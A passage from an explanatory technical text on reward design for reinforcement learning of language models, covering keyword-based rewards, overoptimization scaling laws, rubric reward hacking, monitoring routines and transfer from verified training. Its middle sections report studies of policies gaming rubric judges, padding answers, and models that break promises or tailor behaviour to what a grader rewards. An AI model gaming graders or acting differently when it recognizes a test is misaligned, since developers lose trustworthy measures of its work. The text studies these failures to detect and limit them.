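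A kappa of 0.85 is about twice what physicians or readers of research reports achieve when judging open-ended answers. With a reference, a grader only has to judge whether an answer is equivalent to it, which is much easier than judging how good the answer is. But the exam references averaged about four words. A condolence letter can't be checked against such a short reference, and two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common.

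### Keywords from a longer reference

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, applied references to open-ended requests by checking only selected words. Before training, a language model reads a reference response, lists the points it makes and picks out keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. During training, a program finds these keywords in the policy's response and compares their order with that in the reference. The score for each point is:

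score = length of the longest sequence of keywords common to both, in order ÷ length of the longer keyword list

Suppose the keywords for one point in a bread recipe are *flour*, *water*, *rest* and *bake*, in that order. A response that mentions *flour*, *rest* and *bake* scores 3/4. Repetition lowers the score. A response that mentions all four in order and then repeats *flour* and *water* twice has eight keyword mentions, so it scores 4/8.

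The content reward is the average score over all the points. With three references per request, each point's score is its best match among them. The language model also writes small programs that check features of style such as length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

The table shows the average over five benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at 9.6.

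| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 |
| GRPO with a Skywork reward model | 28.8 |
| GRPO with GPT-4o-mini and a rubric | 28.3 |
| GRPO with keywords and style checks | 31.1 |
| The same, but counting keywords in any order | 17.8 |

All the GRPO runs used 10,000 requests. The last row shows how much the details of the formula matter. When the reward was the share of keywords that appeared anywhere, the policy learned to write at great length to include more of them.

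The full method also added only 0.7% to the time per training step compared with random rewards, while the reward model added 8.3%. Its largest leads over the reward model were 4.9 and 3.6 points, on two benchmarks of following explicit instructions. On two benchmarks where a judge compares whole responses, it led by 1.3 and 1.6 points. One would expect this pattern from a reward that checks for specific content and format.

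GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, so the policy learned from another model's answers rather than from a human standard. Jiang and colleagues could have used expert texts instead, but the formula would still reward answers for resembling the references. An answer that made a better point than any of the references would score lower for lacking their keywords. They also suggest that the content reward captures tone implicitly, which seems doubtful because a tactless letter can contain all the keywords of a kind one.

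### Hide a fact in the task

A developer can also create an answer key by rebuilding the task around a hidden fact. In RLSVR, a method published in July 2026, agents identify which participant saw an incomplete source. The program that removes the material records who received the incomplete version, so it can score the agents' answers exactly, without raters or references.

Suppose four participants each summarize a report on closing a bridge, and one participant's copy lacks the page on costs. An agent reads the four summaries and earns a reward of 1 for naming that participant. Guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. To do better, the agent has to notice what a summary omits, which is part of an editor's skill and hard to capture in a rubric. The developer can make new puzzles from any collection of documents by removing different pages.

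The agent might also win without reading carefully. If the missing page makes the summary shorter, the agent could win by counting words, so a developer would have to keep the summaries similar in length.

A subtler problem is that a good summary leaves things out on purpose. If the missing page held only a list of contractors, the best summaries would not mention it, and nobody could tell who had not seen it. The game can reward an agent only for noticing visible gaps, so it favours participants who cover everything over those who choose well what to include. It also cannot score whether a summary is a pleasure to read.

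## Detect and limit reward hacking

Reward models, rubrics and citation counts stand in for a judgment that would be too slow or expensive to collect for every rollout. The score they give is the *proxy reward*. A policy that trains on a proxy for long enough learns the proxy's errors as well as its standard, so a rising proxy reward doesn't show that the work is getting better. To check whether the work is improving, a developer needs a *reference score*, a more trusted measure kept out of training.

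### How far to optimize

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the score a policy was trained to raise with a separate measure of its quality. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then trained a policy against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

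If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this formula fitted the true score well:

true score = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The slope of the curve is *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, which reaches zero at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). The score there is *b* times that distance. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, for example, quality peaks at *d* = e^1.5, or 4.48:

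| KL divergence | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0 |

The policy reaches four-fifths of the maximum possible gain by a divergence of 4. By 148 it has lost everything it gained, though the proxy reward is at its highest yet. Larger reward models had about the same *a* but a smaller *b*. Lowering *b* to 0.3 moves the peak gain out to a divergence of 106 and raises it to 3.09.

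Gao and colleagues explain the rise and later decline in true quality by two kinds of error. If the proxy were true quality plus unrelated noise that varied as much as the quality, quality would rise half as fast as the proxy but never fall. The decline probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in that data, but worse at three times those lengths.

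The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons, a divergence of at most *K*, and a share *p* of all answers relevant to any one prompt, the gain is at most roughly

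σ √(2 × min(*K*, log(*pM*)))

The best of *N* random draws from a normal distribution averages about σ√(2 log *N*), and *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers. This limit suggests increasing *K* in proportion to log(*pM*). If *p* is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm from 4.6 to 9.2, so a hundred times as much data raises the possible gain by only 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

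Those experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, without reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than picking the best of several answers to get the same improvement. A divergence limit worked out for one method therefore can't be used for the other, and in practice a developer has to measure where the peak is.

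### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Rubrics replace one opaque score with many readable ones, but a policy can still exploit the judge that applies them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. As a check, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its scores were not used for training.

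Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. Using only newly credited criteria isolates what the model is currently learning.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

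By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent progress was false. A test before training would not have predicted this, because on the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and wrongly gave credit on only 10%. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise.

On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

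Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had been fooled in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here adapt the rubric for the feverish baby:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for advice to see a doctor and the reason. The answer gives only the advice. |
| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about serious infection. The answer says only that fever in babies needs attention. |
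| Loose matching | 29.4% | The criterion asks how to take a baby's temperature accurately. The answer mentions a thermometer. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This consistency makes the errors easier to guard against. Whoever writes the criteria can split a compound criterion in two, or state exactly which claim an answer must contain.

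### Credit for the wrong things

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's answers. The panel chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it wasn't.

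| Panel's rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the policy learned to include more. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and false claims increased along with total claims. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including content, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors or other faults.

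The instructions to the panel may have exaggerated the reversal, because graders had to rate conciseness among other qualities and score a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. No people took part in the comparison, and each setting had only one training run. On HealthBench's questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The drop is still worrying because the same policy's HealthBench score had risen by half. If a policy has learned to add content, testing it with a second rubric that mostly rewards content will not reveal the problem.

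### When the hacking starts

A judge has many biases at once, so in ordinary training nobody knows when hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted one bias at a time. A clean judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise or a blessing for the reader. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. On HealthBench it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

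The start of the hacking ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues compared this with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature ÷ odds that a poor answer has it

The ratio was 1.02 for blessings in health answers, which the policy began to exploit at step 68, and 0.57 for self-praise, which it began to exploit at step 460. A feature that often appears in good answers spreads as training reinforces those answers, but one that appears in poor answers spreads only once its reward outweighs the penalty for poor work. A run can therefore look healthy for hundreds of steps before hacking begins.

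### Monitor the run

These studies suggest a routine that a developer can follow with any learned reward:

1. Set aside several hundred prompts that the policy never trains on, preferably from a different source.
2. Every 20 to 25 steps, have the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's answers to them.
3. Plot both scores, along with the average length of the answers and a measure of their variety.
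4. At promising checkpoints, have people compare the answers with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which.
5. Stop when the reference score has not reached a new high for, say, five evaluations in a row, and go back to the best checkpoint.

The second judge should come from a different model family because judges from the same family are more likely to share biases. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

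*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the direction in which the two scores move matters more than the size of the gap between them. One judge may just be stricter, but a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. In the paper's medical run, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward climbed to 72%. The stopping rule would have ended that run around step 340 and restored the version from step 240.

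The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. It is too expensive to score every rollout, but it can be used for occasional checks.

Blind human comparisons catch faults that both judges share, but they need a large enough sample. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a 60% preference for the trained policy is barely distinguishable from chance. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 400 comparisons.

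Comparing early and late answers is a better way to detect reward hacking than reading answers individually. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs, without the clean scores, and had it look for changes over time. In the six runs with hacking, the agent identified when the hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of those runs. For example, a single blessing at the end of a health answer looks harmless, and is recognizable as hacking only from the trend over training.

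### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. A program then computes how probable the same policy finds each token of those answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative. For example, if the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. It moves towards zero as the policy starts to write the way it would if it could see the rubric.

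With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training even though the proxy reward kept rising. The gap reached its best point within 100 steps of the reference score's peak in all four main runs, and its correlation with the reference score was between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best point gave a reference score at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with up to 1.81% below when stopping at the highest proxy reward.

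This signal misses whatever the rubric misses. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, yet the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when the panel could not see the rubric. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the model could read the rubric, but training never raised the policy's score above 0.38 without it. Much of what the policy lacked was therefore knowledge of what each question required, and a few hundred steps of training supplied only a little of that knowledge.

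### Loss of variety

A policy can lose variety even if the judge is right. For the objective with a KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r* ÷ β)

Suppose a model writes two kinds of story equally often before training, and a judge scores one kind 0.6 and the other 0.5. Training with a penalty weight β of 0.05 changes the ratio between them to e², or about 7 to 1. With β at 0.01 the ratio becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and with no penalty the second kind eventually disappears. A 0.1 difference that may be only noise in the judge's scores can therefore determine which kind of story readers get.

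Developers usually measure the variety of a policy's answers by the entropy of its token choices. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, entropy averaged 0.295 over steps 300 to 600 under the ordinary rubric reward. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one hit the length limit. Entropy can fail to reveal such patterns because a policy may vary its words within a single template. Counting how many answers share an opening or headings is a useful second measure.

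Lost variety also slows training, because GRPO has little but noise to learn from when all eight letters are nearly the same.

### What the remedies achieve

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | No measurable gain in quality at a given distance from the start |
| Several reward models together | Reduces hacking without eliminating it |
| Fresh comparisons during training | Large gain in theory, not measured |
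| Stronger judge | 15% to 21% of newly credited medical criteria rejected, compared with 39% to 65% |
| Dropping half the criteria at random | +2.0 and +7.0 points late in training, +0.3 and +2.3 at the best checkpoint |
| Attacking and repairing the rubric beforehand | +3.1 points in picking the better answer |

Gao and colleagues found that the *KL penalty* had the same effect as stopping training earlier. For a given divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the true score. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty is still useful for keeping outputs varied, and for developers who have no reference score for deciding when to stop.

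An *ensemble* averages the scores of several reward models or takes the lowest, so that the policy has to satisfy all of them. It can remove only the errors that its members don't share. If any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance of the error to 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 60% of a single model's, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. This is why ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it, a finding that Yang and colleagues cite.

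*Refreshed preference data* means collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and refitting the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting training to distance *d* into *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the true score by *bd* log *k*. In the example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, four stages would lift the score at *d* = 4.48 from 1.79 to 4.28. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the policy always has as much left to learn. These assumptions also imply that the peak would be *k* times as high for any *k*, which can't remain true as *k* grows.

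*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, removes a random part of each rubric at every step. All the attempts at a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A fixed template that satisfies "well organized" then earns credit only on the steps where that criterion happens to be included. Yang and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks other than the training questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter policy:

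| Reference score | Full rubric | Half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, best checkpoint | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medical, average of steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, best checkpoint | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, average of steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline after the peak much more than it raised the peak, so a developer who monitors the run and keeps the best checkpoint would gain little from it. Training on the full rubric and stopping in time would work better than training with dropout and letting the run continue. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse, and the gains were less consistent for smaller policies. Each setting was run once.

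Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each independently half the time removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping them as a block removes all three half the time. In the experiments, this raised the reference score further and kept slightly more variety. Rubric Curriculum RL, which adds criteria one at a time, also changes the reward before the policy can learn to exploit it.

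*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) looks for ways to game a rubric before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. The revisions hardly lengthened the rubrics. When a model only described possible flaws, without writing the bad answer, accuracy reached just 71.7%.

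Policies trained on these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style. GPT-4.1 judged all the comparisons, and nobody tracked a reference score during training, so the evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect. The method also can't account for tricks that the attacking model doesn't produce.

### Learning to please the grader

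In the examples so far, the policy exploits particular errors, and it can do this without representing the grader at all. A model can learn to always write "Certainly" this way. Some researchers worry about a more general outcome, in which the model represents whatever is grading it and uses that to decide how to act. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. They differ when the grader is wrong or absent, which is when good behaviour matters most.

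Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believes rather than questioning it, because a capable model may recognize the question as a test. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

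| Version of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about what the grader wanted shifted the early version's behaviour by 16 points and the late version's by 78. If the model had simply become more dishonest, it would have broken the promise under both beliefs. Across 14 coding tests, it increasingly sided with the grader, even on matters as trivial as quotation marks, while its response to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not become more suggestible in general. In another experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

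The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. It was a course project on one model, and it doesn't settle whether model size, the amount of training or the kind of task explains the different result.

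Theory gives a reason to expect reward-seeking under some conditions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to follow traits that the reward does not target. In the simplest case, where a share *q* of attempts have the trait, the share grows at a rate proportional to

*q*(1 − *q*) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

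A trait spreads if the attempts that have it happen to score higher, even if nobody intended to reward it. It spreads slowly while it is rare.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework that breaks down the pressures making a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a trick for sums gets practice only on sums. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can take over if the training tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

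If that is right, some remedies for reward hacking may reinforce the strategy of guessing what the judge rewards. Varying the tasks and criteria makes any single trick unreliable, but that strategy still works. Nobody has yet tested whether Rubric Dropout or a similar method has this effect. Monitoring might not reveal it either, because a model that recognizes the test can also tailor its answers to the reference judge.

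## Test whether verified training improves unverified skills

Learned rewards are expensive to build, and policies learn to exploit them. Training would be much simpler if developers could use only tasks with a verifier and still improve the model's advice and prose. That would require *transfer*, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks that weren't in the training. Experiments find transfer, but less of it to conversation than to maths and code.

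### Vary the prompts and the reward separately

A model trained by RLVR on maths and a model trained by RLHF on conversation differ in both their prompts and their reward. If one is better at conversation, we can't tell which difference caused it. Yin and colleagues therefore varied the prompts and the reward separately, which was possible because a reward model can score a solution to a maths problem as easily as it scores a letter.

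All their main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and used the same training method and 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many subjects with reference answers, or open-ended chat requests. A verifier compared final answers with the references, while a Skywork reward model scored whole responses without a reference. They then tested each trained model on maths, code, and two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares the model's replies with another model's.

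| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
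| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A simple way to express transfer is to compare each gain with the gain from training on the skill directly:

transfer ratio = gain from other training ÷ gain from direct training

Chat training raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, 93% of the 8.2-point gain from verified maths training. On the harder AIME problems, the figure was 61%. Maths training raised AlpacaEval scores by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9-point gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, the figure was 71%.

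Changing the prompts and the reward together helped more than the separate gains combined. Compared with training on maths problems with a verifier, replacing only the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and replacing only the maths problems with questions from many subjects added 5.2. Making both changes added 17.9, nearly twice the sum. This is probably because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reward model can score, while a verifier checks only the final answer.

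More verified data did not seem to help with conversation. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many questions from a range of subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training on chat prompts with the reward model produced scores of 34.8 with 1,000 prompts, 46.4 with 3,000, and 61.2 with 5,000. The larger sets also involved more training steps, which may explain part of the rise.

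### Learning to converse or learning to reply

The rise from 4.3 to 29.9 may overstate how much training on maths improves a model's conversation. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer a request at all, and any training that rewards finished answers can correct that. A company with a working assistant already has this improvement.

Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to that company's situation. They trained a model on chat, then trained it further with a verifier, which barely improved its chat and made it worse on one benchmark. Training on maths lowered its AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, while training on questions from many subjects left it at 60.4. Its Arena-Hard score hardly changed, from 79.4 to 80.2 after maths and 78.7 after the many-subject questions.

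The opposite order, maths and then chat, gave the best MATH500 score of any of these runs, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3. But its AlpacaEval score was only 48.8, compared with 61.2 from chat training alone. The AlpacaEval result suggests that maths training interferes with conversation, while the Arena-Hard result suggests it doesn't, and it is hard to say which is right without human readers.

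All the judges were language models. The main one was Qwen2-72B. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged three of the runs again, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for verified maths and 21.9 for chat. The order stayed the same, but chat training's lead shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. On Arena-Hard, chat training led by 14.2 points even after a correction for style, so longer and more heavily formatted replies don't explain the lead. The reward model and the judges could still share other preferences that people don't have.

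The pattern was similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose transfer ratio from maths to AlpacaEval was 43%. But all the models were small, wrote single replies of limited length, and did not reason at length before answering. The results may not hold for long conversations or for frontier models, which do reason at length. The two benchmarks also mix many kinds of request, so their scores don't isolate the effect on fiction or condolence letters.

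### The starting model matters

An earlier study reached a more optimistic conclusion about training on maths alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on maths either by GRPO or by imitating a larger model's solutions. They measured transfer with an index:

transferability index = average relative gain on other tasks ÷ average relative gain on maths

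A rise from 10 to 15 is a relative gain of 50%. The model trained with GRPO had an index of 29% on four tasks that need little reasoning.

| Task | Before | After GRPO | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA: questions in a conversation about a text | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval: following explicit instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
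| HaluEval: recognizing invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Nearly all of that 29% comes from CoQA, where the relative gain was 182% because the starting score was so low. Without CoQA, the index would be under 5%. Part of the gain may again come from learning to answer in the expected form. All four tasks also have right answers or explicit requirements, so they test transfer to other verifiable tasks rather than to taste.

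The large losses after imitation show that the training method matters. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on maths preserved other skills better than imitation did, but gains outside maths were limited.

Transfer to maths is easier to get. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH500 whether it trained on maths, science, logic or puzzles. Its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it trained on those areas directly. Random rewards had raised another Qwen model's MATH500 score by about as much, so apparent transfer from chat to maths may partly be skill from pretraining that almost any training brings out. A run on chat prompts with random rewards would test this, but none of the eight main runs by Yin and colleagues used them.

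Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). Both models improved at maths, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Only the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the difference may come from that earlier training as well as from the model family.

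Cheng and colleagues sorted the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions by approach, such as exhaustive search or algebra. After training, the average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 in comparable samples. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Those approaches may not be new, because an approach that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

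Their theory treats an answer as a choice of approach followed by its execution. In the limiting case, training on maths eliminates every approach except those it favours most, and leaves the proportions among the survivors unchanged. The chance of choosing an approach that suits a new task is then

P(suitable after training) = P₀(favoured and suitable) ÷ P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is the probability before training. Suppose a model asked for a condolence letter starts from a memory half the time, works through a list of points 30% of the time, and argues towards a conclusion 20% of the time. Suppose also that maths training favours lists and arguments.

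| Approaches that make a good letter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| List only | 30% | 60% |
| Memory or list | 80% | 60% |
| Memory only | 50% | 0% |

The same training can therefore help, harm or ruin an untrained skill, depending on what the skill needs and on the model's habits before training. So a developer can't infer from a higher maths score whether the letters got better or worse. The theory assumes a fixed set of approaches, so it doesn't cover a model that learns a new one.

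### Transfer between coding tasks

Transfer is much more reliable between tasks that resemble each other. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of new checks that the code passed, or zero if the code broke any existing test.

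| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro: fixes across several files | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE: new features | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line work | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3: harder command-line work | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4: a revision of version 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon: complete systems | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

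The gains on individual benchmarks can be uncertain. The last row, for example, is a rise from one solved task to five. When pooled, the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, even on the benchmarks released after the team had collected its training tasks.

The original model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the required tests. Mehta and colleagues found that, in tasks only the trained model solved, it kept track of every requirement, based its tests on the request instead of its own code, and avoided breaking what already worked. They conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge of programming.

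Such habits could plausibly help with a business plan or a report, where forgetting a requirement is also a common fault. This experiment can't show whether they do, because a program graded all six benchmarks. The researchers also mention that their employer, Surge AI, had earlier trained a model on office tasks that involved no programming, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. In that case the training transferred to a less similar task, but one that still had a verifier.

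### Code that passes and code that people accept

Verified and unverified qualities can also differ within a single piece of work. Tests can check whether a change to a program works, but the program's maintainers also care whether they can read and extend it. If training on tests improved both equally, code that passed the tests would usually be acceptable to maintainers too.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined whether code that passes tests is also ready to use. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to use.

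| Fault | Among 11 that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working main function but had little relation to the other faults, though four submissions are too few to conclude much. The researchers estimated that the passing submissions needed 26 more minutes of human work on average. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours, so the agent had done much of the work.

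In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four of the projects' own maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores.

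METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
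| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because most of the tasks are of similar length, but they differ greatly depending on whether tests or maintainers judge the same work. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude 4 Opus on the tests but behind it by the maintainers' standard, and METR found GPT-5's code quality much weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

The comparison was partly unfair to the models because they had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment. METR thinks better instructions or a round of feedback could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

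Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample, affecting one of the 27 issues that maintainers checked for it.

### Do the fuzzier skills follow the same curve?

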